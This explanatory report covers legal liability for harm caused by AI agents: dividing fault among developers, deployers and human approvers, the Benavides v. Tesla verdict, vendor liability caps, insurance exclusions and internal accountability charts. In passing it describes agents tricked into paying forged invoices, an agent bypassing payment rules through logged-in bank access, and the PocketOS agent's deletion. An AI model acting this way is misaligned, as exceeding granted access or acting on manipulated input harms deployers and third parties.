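The approver's mistake does not automatically free the firms that supplied the system either. A builder might argue that her approval broke the chain of causation between its product and the harm. American courts usually reject that argument if a reasonable firm would have expected the later carelessness. After decades of research on automation bias, a builder can hardly claim it never expected a tired employee to click "approve". Her carelessness can still reduce the builder's share of the damages, and juries have divided fault in this way between drivers and the makers of driver-assistance systems.

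## How courts divide a loss among several responsible parties

Every party in a decision chain can try to blame the others, as when a builder blames the approver. Courts first decide whose failures legally caused the harm, and then how much each party pays.

Suppose the landlord's AI agent also controls the building's water pressure. The model proposes a pressure far above what the old pipes can take. The landlord had switched off the policy check's pressure limit after it kept interrupting maintenance, and the caretaker approves the request without reading it. A pipe bursts and floods the shop next door, ruining $90,000 of stock. The developer sold the landlord the finished agent, so there is no separate application builder. The shop has no contract with the developer, the landlord or the caretaker.

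### Why every failure can count as a cause

As in the payment example, all three failures pass the but-for test, so nobody escapes liability just by showing that someone else could also have prevented the flood.

The Florida Supreme Court applied this reasoning in *Ruiz v. Tenet Hialeah Healthsystem* (2018). A woman bled to death during an operation on a tumour that her neurosurgeon had not biopsied. Her husband also sued an anaesthetist who had evaluated her beforehand, alleging that he had missed abnormal test results. The lower courts ruled for the anaesthetist without letting the jury decide. The Supreme Court reversed because the appeals court had confused a proximate cause with the primary cause. The anaesthetist resembled a human approver because he was accused of failing to stop what others went on to do.

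The but-for test gives an odd result when either of two failures would have been enough to cause the loss. Suppose the approval screen did not show the proposed pressure, and the caretaker never looked at the screen. Fixing the screen alone would not have helped, because he wasn't looking, and looking would not have helped, because the number wasn't there. Applied strictly, the test means that neither the badly designed screen nor the caretaker's inattention caused the loss. When two fires merge and either alone would have destroyed a house, American courts generally treat both as causes, but it is less certain that they would do the same for two omissions.

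### When a later human decision breaks the link

The developer and the landlord's insurer might both argue that the caretaker's approval was a *superseding cause* of the flood, meaning a later act that relieves earlier parties of liability. Because the approver acts last, he is the only party who cannot make this argument about any of the others.

An approver's ordinary carelessness, such as clicking without reading, usually does not break the causal link between an earlier party's fault and the loss. The plaintiffs in *Benavides v. Tesla*, a Florida case about a fatal car crash, argued that only "highly unusual, extraordinary, or bizarre" conduct would free the manufacturer from liability. The question is harder if the screen warned the caretaker that the pipes would burst and he approved anyway, because he knowingly chose the risk. If he approved the request to flood a shopkeeper he disliked,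 his act would normally break the link, unless the missing limit was meant to prevent sabotage.

### Turning fault into money

Suppose a jury assigns 20% of the fault to the developer, 60% to the landlord and 20% to the caretaker. Jurors typically consider how careless each party was, what it knew, and how closely its conduct was connected to the harm, but they have no formula for turning these factors into percentages.

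Yao would use the agent's log to find where the agent departed from the task the user had authorised. If the landlord had authorised it to adjust only the temperature, the change in pressure would count heavily against the developer. If pressure was part of the job and the caretaker saw the pressure figure, more of the fault would lie with the landlord's side. This is a sensible way to organise the evidence, but the jury must still decide what share of the fault each party bears.

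The landlord is liable for 80% of the loss. He bears 60% for his own carelessness in switching off the limit, and 20% for the caretaker's fault, because he employs the caretaker. Shifting fault between the two men would not change the total the landlord owes.

Under *several liability*, each party owes only its own share, so the landlord pays $72,000 and the developer $18,000. Under *joint and several liability*, the shop can collect the full $90,000 from either. If the landlord pays it all, he can claim $18,000 from the developer through a claim for *contribution*. The difference matters when somebody cannot pay. In the table, the caretaker is assumed to have no money.

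| | Landlord pays | Developer pays | Shop loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability, both can pay | $72,000 | $18,000 | $0 |
| Several liability, developer insolvent | $72,000 | $0 | $18,000 |
| Joint and several, developer insolvent | $90,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Several liability, landlord insolvent | $0 | $18,000 | $72,000 |
| Joint and several, landlord insolvent | $0 | $90,000 | $0 |

Many American states have restricted joint and several liability because of outcomes like the one in the last row, where a developer with 20% of the fault pays for the whole loss and is left with a worthless claim for $72,000. Other places have kept it to avoid the outcome in the row above, where the shop loses most of its stock despite having done nothing wrong.

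Florida generally uses several liability. Texas generally makes a defendant liable for the whole loss only if its share of responsibility exceeds 50%, so this landlord would be liable for the whole loss but the developer would not. California keeps joint liability for financial losses such as the ruined stock, but not for pain and suffering. England and the EU's product liability directive both use joint and several liability.

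Under *comparative fault*, the shop's own carelessness reduces what it can recover. If it had left the boxes on the floor after two earlier floods and the jury assigned it 10% of the fault, it would recover at most $81,000. In most states, a claimant with more than half of the fault recovers nothing, and in some of these states, neither does a claimant with exactly half. A few states still reject the claim if the claimant was at fault at all.

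### Benavides v. Tesla

No reported verdict appears to have divided fault among a language model's developer, a deployer and an approver. The closest large case concerns a driver and a partly self-driving car. The facts of that case come mainly from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025).

On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S near Key Largo with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver has to watch the road. It limited the car to 45 miles per hour on that road, but McGee overrode the limit by pressing the accelerator and reached 62. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign at the end of the road and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died,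 and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly hurt.

The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it did not sound an alarm or apply the emergency brakes.

Autopilot's safeguards resembled those around an AI agent. According to the owner's manual, the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the software let drivers use it on this road. Autopilot shut itself off for the rest of a trip if the driver ignored too many warnings, which had happened to McGee 23 times in three months. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and switched it on again. The car also monitored whether his hands were on the wheel. According to Tesla (2025), they were on it for the final 20 seconds, so he passed this check while looking for his phone.

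Tesla argued that McGee was the sole cause of the crash. He admitted that he knew the car was not self-driving, that watching the road was his job, and that he would have seen the intersection if he had looked up. The plaintiffs' own expert agreed that McGee was better placed than Tesla to avoid the crash in the last five seconds. Tesla also argued that McGee's foot was on the accelerator and that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented the crash.

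The plaintiffs replied that Tesla's design had made McGee's carelessness more likely. He testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes. The plaintiffs' experts said that Tesla should have kept Autopilot off roads it was not built for, monitored drivers better, and locked repeat offenders out for a week. Federal accident investigators had recommended such road restrictions in 2017. General Motors already restricted its own system to suitable roads, just as at least one tugboat operator had already adopted radios in *The T.J. Hooper*.

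Causation was harder to prove. An expert can show that a week-long lockout would have switched Autopilot off, just as an expert can rerun a policy check, but it is much harder to show that McGee would then have left his phone on the floor. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that he might have crashed anyway. In June 2025 Judge Beth Bloom nevertheless let the design claim go to a jury. She reasoned that the plaintiffs did not have to rule out that possibility with certainty and, relying on *Ruiz*, that an injury can have several proximate causes.

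In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. McGee was not a defendant because he had already settled, as Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) explains. Hanson Bridgett (2025), a law firm, gives the jury's full figures as $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo. Tesla owed a third of that, less a fraction:

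- $59 million × 0.33 = $19.47 million
- $70 million × 0.33 = $23.1 million

Tesla's share of the compensation was $42.57 million. The remaining $86.43 million was McGee's share, which the victims could not collect from Tesla. For that share, they had only whatever McGee had paid to settle.

The jury added $200 million in *punitive damages*, which punish a defendant and are separate from compensation. McGee's 67% share of the fault did not reduce them, and Tesla owed about $243 million in total. Tesla had earlier turned down an offer to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune (2025).

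Tesla asked the judge to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. It argued that McGee's share of the fault should be much closer to 100%, and that evidence about Elon Musk's statements, other crashes and Tesla's handling of the crash data had swayed jurors. It also argued that Florida caps punitive damages at three times the compensation a defendant owes after the reduction for others' fault, which would make the cap about $128 million. A cap of three times the full $129 million would be $387 million, too high to reduce the punitive award.

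Judge Bloom upheld the whole judgment on 20 February 2026, finding that the trial evidence "more than supported" the verdict, according to Electrek. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. In July, business groups supported Tesla in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which argues that the verdict punishes the company for offering one safety feature without adding several more. The Chamber's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) page still listed the appeal as pending in August.

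The 33% is a poor guide to other cases because juries do not explain their percentages and the appeals court may order a new trial. Judge Bloom's reasoning on causation is more useful because it applies ordinary Florida law. Under that reasoning, the firm that designed the system can still be liable even if a person admits that the job was his and that he failed at it.

Who was suing also mattered. In the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the driver had been drinking and the jury found for Tesla, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. Benavides Leon and Angulo were bystanders. If McGee had been injured and sued Tesla himself, his 67% share of the fault would have prevented him from recovering anything in most states.

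### Britain's automated vehicles

Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 is meant to spare victims of self-driving cars this kind of dispute. If an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate the people who are hurt. They don't have to prove that anybody was careless or that the car was defective. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was legally responsible, such as the manufacturer.

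The Act covers death, injury and, up to a limit, property damage, but not damage to the car itself. A victim's own carelessness reduces the payment, and the insurer owes nothing to the person in charge of the car if the accident happened entirely because that person let the car drive itself when it was not appropriate. If the owner skipped a software update that he knew was critical to safety, the insurer can refuse his claim or recover from him what it paid to others.

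Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driving seat is the *user-in-charge*. While an approved self-driving feature is on, this person generally commits no offence through the way the car drives. They must stay fit to drive and, when the car signals them to take over, do so by the end of a period long enough to do it safely. If they don't, they are responsible as a driver again. They also remain responsible for matters such as insurance. A company authorised by the government, often the manufacturer, is responsible to the regulator for how the car drives itself. In 2025 the government said it planned to put the Act fully into effect in the second half of 2027.

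Neither Act would have helped McGee, because Autopilot requires the driver's constant attention and so does not count as self-driving. But his victims would probably have been better off in Britain, where drivers must carry unlimited insurance for injuries to others and liability is joint and several. McGee's insurer would normally have paid them in full and then sought a contribution from Tesla.

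### What carries over to the office

Under the British approach, the landlord's insurer would pay the shopkeeper the $90,000 for the flood and then seek $18,000 from the developer. The shopkeeper would not need to see the agent's logs or say who was most at fault. The insurer would bear the risk that the developer is insolvent, which it can assess better than the shopkeeper can.

The scheme depends on every car having a registration number, an owner and compulsory insurance, and on the government deciding which cars count as self-driving. Office software has no such arrangements, and a company can start a hundred copies of a purchasing agent in an afternoon without telling anyone. To apply the scheme to AI agents, lawmakers would have to decide which agents need insurance and what counts as one agent. They would also have to extend it to purely financial losses, such as those of an unpaid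 supplier.

The immunity is harder to apply to office approvers. A British user-in-charge may stop watching the road until the car clearly signals them to take over. The employee in the payment example has to judge every request that reaches her, so her job is more like McGee's. An equivalent rule for offices could protect an approver unless the request identified the specific danger and left her time to investigate it. That would require a model or policy check that can detect when a person needs to step in, but the forged invoices that reach her are the ones both have missed.

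An approver's employer is easier to hold liable than McGee was, for two reasons. McGee had seconds to react, whereas the employer decides how long an approver has for each request. Because an employer is liable for its employee's share, that share does not disappear as McGee's did. If McGee had been driving for work, his employer would normally have been liable for his 67%.

That helps outsiders such as the shopkeeper, but most of the losses in the payment example fall on the company that deployed the agent. If the company sues the developer over a $5,000 payment to a fraudster, its own fault counts against it, as an injured Autopilot driver's would, and its approver's mistakes count as its own. With 67% of the fault, it would recover $1,650 in a state that simply reduces the award by the plaintiff's share of fault, and nothing in most other states, unless its contract with the developer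 entitles it to more.

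## How contracts and insurance move the loss

Contracts usually reduce what a customer can recover from an AI supplier. Suppliers' standard terms make the customer responsible for what an agent does and limit what the supplier can owe. Insurance may cover part of the loss that stays with the customer, although American insurers now have standard wording for excluding harm from generative AI.

### What the victim can claim and what the firms have agreed

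Suppose the landlord whose AI agent scalded a tenant had signed a contract under which the application builder owes nothing for injuries. The tenant never agreed to that, so she can still sue the builder. Once someone has paid her, the contract helps determine whether the landlord or the builder bears the cost.

A *liability cap* sets the most that one party can owe the other. An indemnity obliges one party to cover the other's loss, usually when an outsider sues. If the landlord has promised the builder an indemnity, the tenant can collect from the builder, and the builder can then recover that money from the landlord. Many American courts require clear wording before they make one firm pay for another's carelessness.

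Some people who look like outsiders have accepted the agent supplier's terms, including consumers who use the agent and some shops. OpenAI's *Merchant feed terms of service* cap OpenAI's liability to a merchant at $1,000.

### What three suppliers' terms require

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, make users responsible for what its agents do and buy on their behalf. Users must set appropriate limits, review the agents' actions and report payment errors to the bank or payment provider. The shopper with the $450 coffee machine would have to go to her bank, but the card rules probably make her pay the charge.

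Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* leave the customer to judge "where human review is appropriate". AWS's responsible AI policy (2025) is stricter and requires human oversight of consequential decisions, such as those about hiring, credit or medical care. For its agent payments service, AWS makes customers "solely responsible for any transactions, disputes, or payments liability". They must also add suitable safeguards, such as a human in the loop.

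None of these terms specifies how long a reviewer needs or how many errors she should catch. If the payment company's approver has under a minute for each request, the supplier can argue after a loss that the review was inadequate. It makes sense to give the deployer the duty to provide adequate review, because the deployer controls her workload. But the clause also benefits a supplier whose approval screen is confusing.

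The table compares the terms for business customers. It uses the agreement that AWS (2026) updated in June and the May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement. OpenAI's January 2026 version keeps the twelve-month cap, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* (2026).

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on what the supplier owes | What the customer paid in the previous 12 months | What the customer paid in the previous 12 months | What the customer paid in the previous 12 months for the service that caused the loss |
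| Lost profits and other indirect losses | Supplier doesn't pay, with exceptions such as gross negligence | Supplier doesn't pay | Supplier doesn't pay |
| Supplier's indemnity | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims |
| Customer's indemnity | Claims about its applications, its content or prohibited use | Claims about its inputs or prohibited use | Outsiders' claims about its use of the services |

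AWS's cap can be much lower than the customer's total bill. If a company spends $60,000 a year with AWS but only $3,000 of that on the policy engine that failed, the cap is $3,000.

The AI suppliers' indemnities cover claims that the service or its output infringes a copyright or another intellectual property right. Developers can influence that risk when they choose training data. The indemnities would not cover claims by a scalded tenant or an unpaid supplier. OpenAI also withdraws its protection for output if the customer disabled or ignored relevant safety features, such as a filter.

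Vendors accept even less liability for trial versions. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limit its liability for beta services to $1,000 or twelve months' fees, whichever is lower. New agent features often start as trials. AWS, for example, added its agent payments terms in May 2026 and, according to ConductAtlas (2026), removed the "Preview" label only in September.

Large customers can sometimes negotiate better terms, but caps are common. The industry statistics site State of AI lists March 2025 figures from the contract-data firm TermScout, in which 88% of AI vendors capped their own liability and 33% offered an intellectual property indemnity. The blog post *The Contract You Signed Before Your AI Agent Existed* reports the first figure as 88% capping liability at a single month's fee, which is a much stronger claim.

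### A $1 million error

A deployer pays a vendor $60,000 a year for an agent, and their contract caps damages at twelve months' fees. If the agent makes an error that costs the deployer $1 million, the vendor pays at most $60,000 and the deployer bears at least $940,000.

The deployer may well recover less than $60,000. It still has to show that the vendor broke the contract or was otherwise liable, which is difficult if the vendor supplied the agent "as is". If $970,000 of the loss is lost profit, the ban on indirect damages leaves a claim for only $30,000. If the error happens after three months, the deployer has paid only $15,000 in fees, which is the cap under terms like Anthropic's.

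A cap on total liability applies to repeated errors combined. The payment company loses $100,000 a month, or $1.2 million a year, in small amounts, but it can claim at most $60,000 for all the wrong payments together.

Now suppose that the $1 million is an outsider's loss, and that both firms are liable to the outsider for all of it. If the outsider collects from the deployer, the deployer can again recover at most $60,000 from the vendor. If the outsider collects from the vendor, the result depends on the indemnity:

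- If the deployer has promised to cover such claims without a cap, the vendor can pass on the full $1 million. The deployer is then $60,000 worse off than if the outsider had sued it instead.
- If there is no indemnity and the cap protects both sides, the deployer might owe the vendor only $60,000. The vendor would then bear $940,000.

The second result explains why suppliers want an uncapped indemnity as well as a cap. AWS's terms include both, and the cap does not apply to customers' promise to cover third-party claims about their use of the services.

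### When a cap does not hold

Contracts usually list exceptions to the cap, commonly indemnities, unpaid fees, breaches of confidentiality, deliberate wrongdoing and gross negligence (an extreme departure from ordinary care). OpenAI's May 2025 agreement lifts the cap for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. Anthropic lists only indemnities as an exception, but applies its limits only as far as the law allows.

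That qualification matters in California, whose law governs Anthropic's contracts with American customers. A California statute prevents parties from using a contract to escape responsibility for their own fraud or wilful injury. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the state's supreme court held that the statute also bars clauses that merely limit damages for wilful injury. Parties can still limit damages for an ordinary breach of contract. A developer could not rely on its cap if it deliberately harmed a customer, but it probably could if its model misread an invoice.

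American courts normally enforce liability caps between businesses. Consumers have a better chance of defeating a cap as *unconscionable*, meaning extremely unfair and accepted with little real choice. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* warns that this doctrine could also defeat terms that make users responsible for everything.

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make the user responsible for the agent's actions and limit Anthropic's liability to six months' payments or $100, whichever is higher. If that cap holds, someone who pays $20 a month could recover at most $120 from Anthropic. The terms also state that some jurisdictions don't allow such limits.

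European law is stricter. Under the EU's 1993 directive on unfair terms, a consumer is not bound by a standard term that creates a significant imbalance against her, contrary to good faith. For the harm it covers, the new product liability directive goes further by barring manufacturers from using a contract to exclude or limit what they owe an injured person, even if that person agreed to the terms.

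Business customers get some protection too. German courts review standard terms between companies and often reject broad limits on liability for essential obligations. In Britain, a business cannot exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and many other limits in its standard terms must be reasonable. A $60,000 cap might pass that test if the customer could have bought insurance or paid more for a higher cap.

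### Which insurance policy might pay

A company that cannot recover its loss from the vendor may turn to its own insurer. Most business policies cover particular kinds of loss, so one agent's mistakes can fall under different policies.

| Policy | What it usually covers | How it might respond to an agent's mistake |
|---|---|---|
| General liability | Outsiders' injuries and property damage, and some wrongs such as defamation | Could pay the scalded tenant, but not a supplier who lost only money |
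| Cyber | Data breaches, intrusions and recovery from attacks, sometimes payment fraud | Could pay if an agent exposes customer records. A fraudulent payment that the company's own agent sends is harder to classify |
| Technology errors and omissions | Customers' claims that a technology product or service failed | Could protect an application builder whose agent loses a client's money |
| Directors' and officers' | Claims that managers ran the company badly or misled investors | Could pay if shareholders sue over ignored warnings, but not for the agent's mistake itself |

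A general liability policy won't pay for the forged invoice, because the company has lost its own money. *The Contract You Signed Before Your AI Agent Existed* notes that insurers designed most cyber policies around breaches and intrusions, so it is unclear whether they cover a payment that a fraudster tricked an agent into authorising. Many companies buy separate crime insurance for payment fraud, but it often has a low limit, and some insurers require an employee to phone the supplier before the company pays into a new account. A company that lets an agent skip the call could lose its cover.

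When an insurer pays, it normally takes over its customer's claim against anyone else responsible. The vendor's cap still applies, so an insurer that paid the whole $1 million could recover at most $60,000 from the vendor. The insurer therefore has good reason to read the deployer's contracts before setting a premium.

### The January 2026 exclusions

The Insurance Services Office (ISO) writes standard policy wording that many American insurers use. According to PropertyCasualty360 (2025), it proposed new general liability forms on generative AI to take effect on 1 January 2026. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI. ISO's *Exclusion* (2025), form CG 40 48, removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation. A third form is for policies that cover products and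 completed work.

Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* defines generative AI as a machine-based learning system or model, trained on data, that can "create content or responses". A language model that proposes a water temperature clearly fits this definition, but a policy check with fixed rules does not, because it is not trained on data.

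Under the CG 40 47 exclusion, the landlord's insurer would argue that the burns arose out of the model's proposal. The landlord could reply that they arose from the caretaker's careless approval. Many American courts require only a loose causal connection for "arising out of", although some read exclusions more narrowly. The landlord's reply is also awkward for him because he has to stress the model's error to get money from the application builder.

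The exclusion does not reduce what the landlord owes the tenant, but it can still hurt her, because a $400,000 judgment is worth little if he has neither insurance nor savings.

Insurers choose whether to use the forms, as Cohen Seglias' *New Generative AI Insurance Exclusion* explains. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W.R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI risks. AIG said it had no plans at that time to use its exclusions. Berkley's wording excluded almost any use of AI from directors', professional and fiduciary policies, so the exclusions are not limited to general liability.

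A lawyer who handles coverage disputes told Insurance Journal in July that more insurers were filing to use the ISO forms (*Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026). A filing only gives an insurer the option to use them, so it doesn't show how many customers have lost cover. A Clyde & Co lawyer quoted in Insurance News, an Australian trade publication, expected the 2026 renewals to give the first real indication. A deployer has to read its own policy to find out whether it is still covered.

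### Policies written for AI

Some insurers sell the AI cover that others are removing. Fenwick, a law firm, finds that insurers are making their position on AI explicit, more often by excluding it than by offering new cover.

Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering a policy backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. Both companies first test the system, and the policy can pay if performance later falls below an agreed level. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, combines insurance for agents with audits against its own safety standard.

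Such a policy needs a measurable baseline, which in the payment example could be the current rate of wrong proposals. If a model update doubled that rate, the policy could cover the extra $100,000 a month. Covering the first $100,000 would not make sense, because the company expects that loss every month and an insurer would have to charge more than $1.2 million a year to cover it.

An insurer can measure the rate of wrong proposals fairly easily from past invoices, but it is much harder to measure how often an agent will do something nobody has seen before, as in the PocketOS deletion. The insurer therefore has to look at what the agent can access and what would stop it.

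### Can insurers regulate agents?

In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue that insurers can make their customers safer, sometimes better than governments can. An insurer sees losses at many firms, learns which precautions work, and can charge careless customers more. American boiler insurers have sent out inspectors since the nineteenth century. After ransomware losses rose, many cyber insurers began to require a second proof of identity at login.

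Suppose a deployer has a 2% chance each year of a $1 million agent error. The expected loss is $20,000 a year, and an insurer might charge $30,000 to cover its costs and profit as well. If a hard limit on transfers halves the risk, the premium could fall to $15,000, saving the deployer $15,000 a year before any accident or court ruling.

This works only if the insurer can tell the two deployers apart. If it insures 100 similar firms for a year, the chance of exactly one loss is about 27% when each firm's risk is 2%, and about 37% when it is 1%. The insurer would therefore learn very little from one loss about whether the limit works. More years of data would normally solve the problem, but by then the firms would be using different models.

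The insurer could inspect each agent instead of waiting for losses. But if an inspection costs $20,000, a $30,000 premium leaves only $10,000 to cover an expected loss of $20,000. Excluding AI from the policy, by contrast, costs almost nothing once the standard form exists. *ISO Makes AI Excludable*, an insurance newsletter, predicts ready-made wording could make exclusion the default within one renewal cycle.

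Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz are sceptical of insurers as regulators more generally in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). An insurer can often protect itself without making the customer safer, by raising prices, lowering limits or excluding a risk. If it pays for an inspection that improves the customer's agent, the customer can move to a cheaper insurer the following year.

AI also exposes insurers to simultaneous losses, because thousands of deployers may use the same model and one faulty update could produce claims from all of them. An insurer can survive a $1 million loss at one customer far more easily than the same loss at 10,000, which would total $10 billion. Checking each deployer's approval screen would do little to reduce that risk, but a strict transfer limit at each firm would help.

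The case for insurers as regulators is strongest for large deployments, where the premium is high enough to pay for an inspection. It is also stronger for guardrails that an insurer can verify cheaply, such as a fixed spending limit or a rule that checks account numbers. A human approver is harder to assess without planting errors for her to catch. If a small landlord uses one AI agent to manage a boiler, the insurer is more likely to add a one-page exclusion to his policy than to test the caretaker who approves the agent's decisions.

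## Assigning responsibility inside the firm

The deployer bears any loss that neither a supplier nor an insurer covers, and then has to work out who inside the firm could have prevented it. Suppose the payment company has sent $4,000 to a fraudster, and the finance director asks four teams what happened. The technology team chose a model that had passed its tests. The payments team wrote a rule that compares the supplier's name with the approved list, and expected the approvers to check the bank details. The approvers saw a name and an amount, and assumed the software had checked the account number. The security team gave the agent the bank credentials that the payments team had requested. All four teams did their jobs, but none had been assigned to compare the account number with the company's records.

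The unpaid supplier can claim the price without showing which employee, if any, made a mistake. In a negligence case, a missing check can be enough to make the company liable even if no particular employee was supposed to provide it.

Deloitte's *From AI autonomy to accountable action* warns that firms may ask who was responsible for design, deployment or oversight only after something has gone wrong. By then, each team has a reason to describe its own job narrowly.

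### Responsibility charts and the agent as "driver"

Many firms divide work with a RACI chart, which lists tasks down the side and people across the top. For each task, a person can be responsible (does the work), accountable (answers for the result), consulted or informed. By convention, each task has only one accountable person. A DACI chart assigns similar roles for decisions. The driver prepares the decision and keeps it moving, the approver makes it, the contributors advise, and the informed hear the outcome.

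In *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents*, Mo, Kang and colleagues (2025) use a DACI chart to assign responsibility in an example where an AI agent misunderstands a user's command to call someone. In their chart, the agent is the driver, the user is the approver, the company that made the agent is the contributor, and the person who receives the call is the informed party. As driver, the agent "is expected to take the largest share of responsibilities". The user also bears some of the consequences for not noticing the mistake in time. The company may be liable if an obvious flaw in its code caused severe harm.

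The objection is that the agent cannot bear its share. Suppose the chart gave the agent 50% of the responsibility for a $5,000 loss, and the user and the manufacturer 25% each. The agent has no money, so whoever suffered the loss would not recover $2,500 of it. Switching the agent off would not punish it. A court could not question it under oath, and its explanation would be weak evidence, like the PocketOS agent's "confession".

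Mo and colleagues expect accountability mechanisms to make agents "accept and bear relevant consequences", but don't explain how. As an alternative to the chart, they also propose assigning responsibility to those who caused the damage and could reasonably have foreseen it. This works better because it points to the people who chose the agent and set its limits.

"Driver" reasonably describes the agent's work, since it reads the invoice and prepares the payment, but that doesn't mean the agent should answer for the result. A RACI chart can make this distinction by listing the agent as doing the work and a person as accountable for it. The "approver" label is unfair to the user in the phone example, who asked for one call and got a different one.

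### The payment chart with human owners

The payment company could use the same kind of chart for the decisions that people make about the agent. In the table, "approver" means the person who makes the decision and is accountable for its result, not the employee who approves individual payments.

| Decision | Driver | Approver and owner | Contributors | Informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which model version the agent uses | AI engineer | Head of finance systems | Application builder | Accounts staff |
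| The payment rules, including the $5,000 limit | Payments analyst | Head of supplier payments | Guardrail vendor, auditors | Accounts staff |
| The agent's bank credentials | Security engineer | Treasurer | The bank | Head of supplier payments |
| Which payments need approval, and how many each employee reviews | Head of supplier payments | Finance director | Accounts staff | Auditors |

The company should write the names of the responsible person and a deputy beside each job title, and add a row if different people own different rules. The agent has no role because it makes none of these decisions. The accounts employee still decides on individual payments, but she is responsible only for the checks that her screen and workload allow.

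Under this chart, the head of supplier payments is responsible for the missing account check. If the agent had bypassed the rules through a browser logged in to the bank, the treasurer would have to explain why it had that access. The finance director would answer for giving one employee 9,840 requests a month. She should also be responsible for the whole process, because a failure can arise between two teams, as it did with the forged invoice.

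According to IMDA, the professional services firm PwC Singapore has an overall "use case owner" for an agent that drafts sections of internal reports. The owner is accountable for responsible use and for ensuring suitable human oversight. Risk staff advise on controls, the team that built the system maintains its guardrails and watches for model changes, and subject specialists review the drafts.

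A rule's owner needs the power to change the rule and pause the agent. Without it, she is in what Elish called a "moral crumple zone", where she takes the blame for failures she had little control over. She should also receive the alerts about her rule and be responsible for acting on them, so that they aren't neglected as the 97 e-mails at Knight Capital were.

In discussing the EU's AI Act, IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says firms need evidence of who reviews the system, what that person may decide, when they must step in, and what happened when the system behaved abnormally. It says an organisational chart is not an oversight control. The Act's text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to "natural persons", so naming a department would not be enough. Deployers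 remain free to organise their own resources and can choose the people.

### Named managers in British finance

Britain's Senior Managers Regime requires banks, insurers and many other financial firms to make named individuals responsible for particular areas of the business. It would cover a bank that used an AI agent to pay its suppliers, but not an ordinary company that used the same agent.

*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a report commissioned by the board of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), explains how the regime works. A firm allocates responsibilities to senior managers, sets out each person's in a formal statement, and applies to the regulator to approve the appointments. Each manager must take "reasonable steps" to prevent rule breaches in their area. If the firm breaks a rule there and the regulator proves that the manager did not take such steps, it can fine the manager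 or ban them from similar jobs.

In 2018, TSB, a British bank, moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system. The system failed, and many customers could not use their accounts. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority, a UK bank regulator, fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. He had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB properly checked whether its main technology supplier was ready. A senior manager who accepts a vendor's assurance that its policy engine works could face the same criticism.

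Mills thinks the regime works well when AI recommends and a person decides. Oversight becomes harder once AI prepares actions for people to authorise. If people only watch AI act within set limits, managers may struggle to show they had meaningful control. No firm that took part in the review argued for changing the regime's accountability model, but respondents asked for clearer guidance on what counts as reasonable steps.

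A parliamentary committee had asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of 2026 on senior managers' accountability for harm caused by AI, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. In *Report issued by the Mills Review*, A&O Shearman expected a publication on "good and poor practice" during the year.

Firms also have to cover senior managers' jobs while they are vacant. Under changes that took effect on 24 April 2026, the FCA gives a firm twelve weeks to apply for approval of a replacement, who can do the job until the regulator decides. The conduct rules for senior managers apply in the meantime. Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) describes a bill that would let firms fill some senior posts by notifying the regulator instead of waiting for its approval, without reducing the managers' duties.

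The regime assigns managers responsibility for broad areas, so one manager may be responsible for all of a bank's technology. She still needs an internal chart to show how she controlled a particular payment rule.

### Directors' duties in Delaware

About two thirds of the 500 largest American companies are incorporated in Delaware. Its courts require directors to try in good faith to set up a system that alerts them to the company's main legal risks, and to respond to serious warnings. This is often called the *Caremark* duty, after a 1996 case. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, a Delaware court held that officers, the senior executives who run a company, owe a similar duty, normally limited to the areas they manage.

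Directors who breach this duty can owe the company damages, which insurance often pays. Shareholders usually bring the claim on the company's behalf. The company's charter cannot excuse bad faith, but most claims fail because shareholders have to prove it, and bad faith goes well beyond carelessness.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) was an exception at the first stage. Contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries had killed three people, and the company had to recall all its products and lay off more than a third of its workforce. Delaware's supreme court let the shareholders' claim proceed because, on the facts they alleged, the board had no food safety committee and no procedure requiring managers to report to it on food safety. The court did not accept managers' routine dealings with food inspectors as a substitute for a board-level system.

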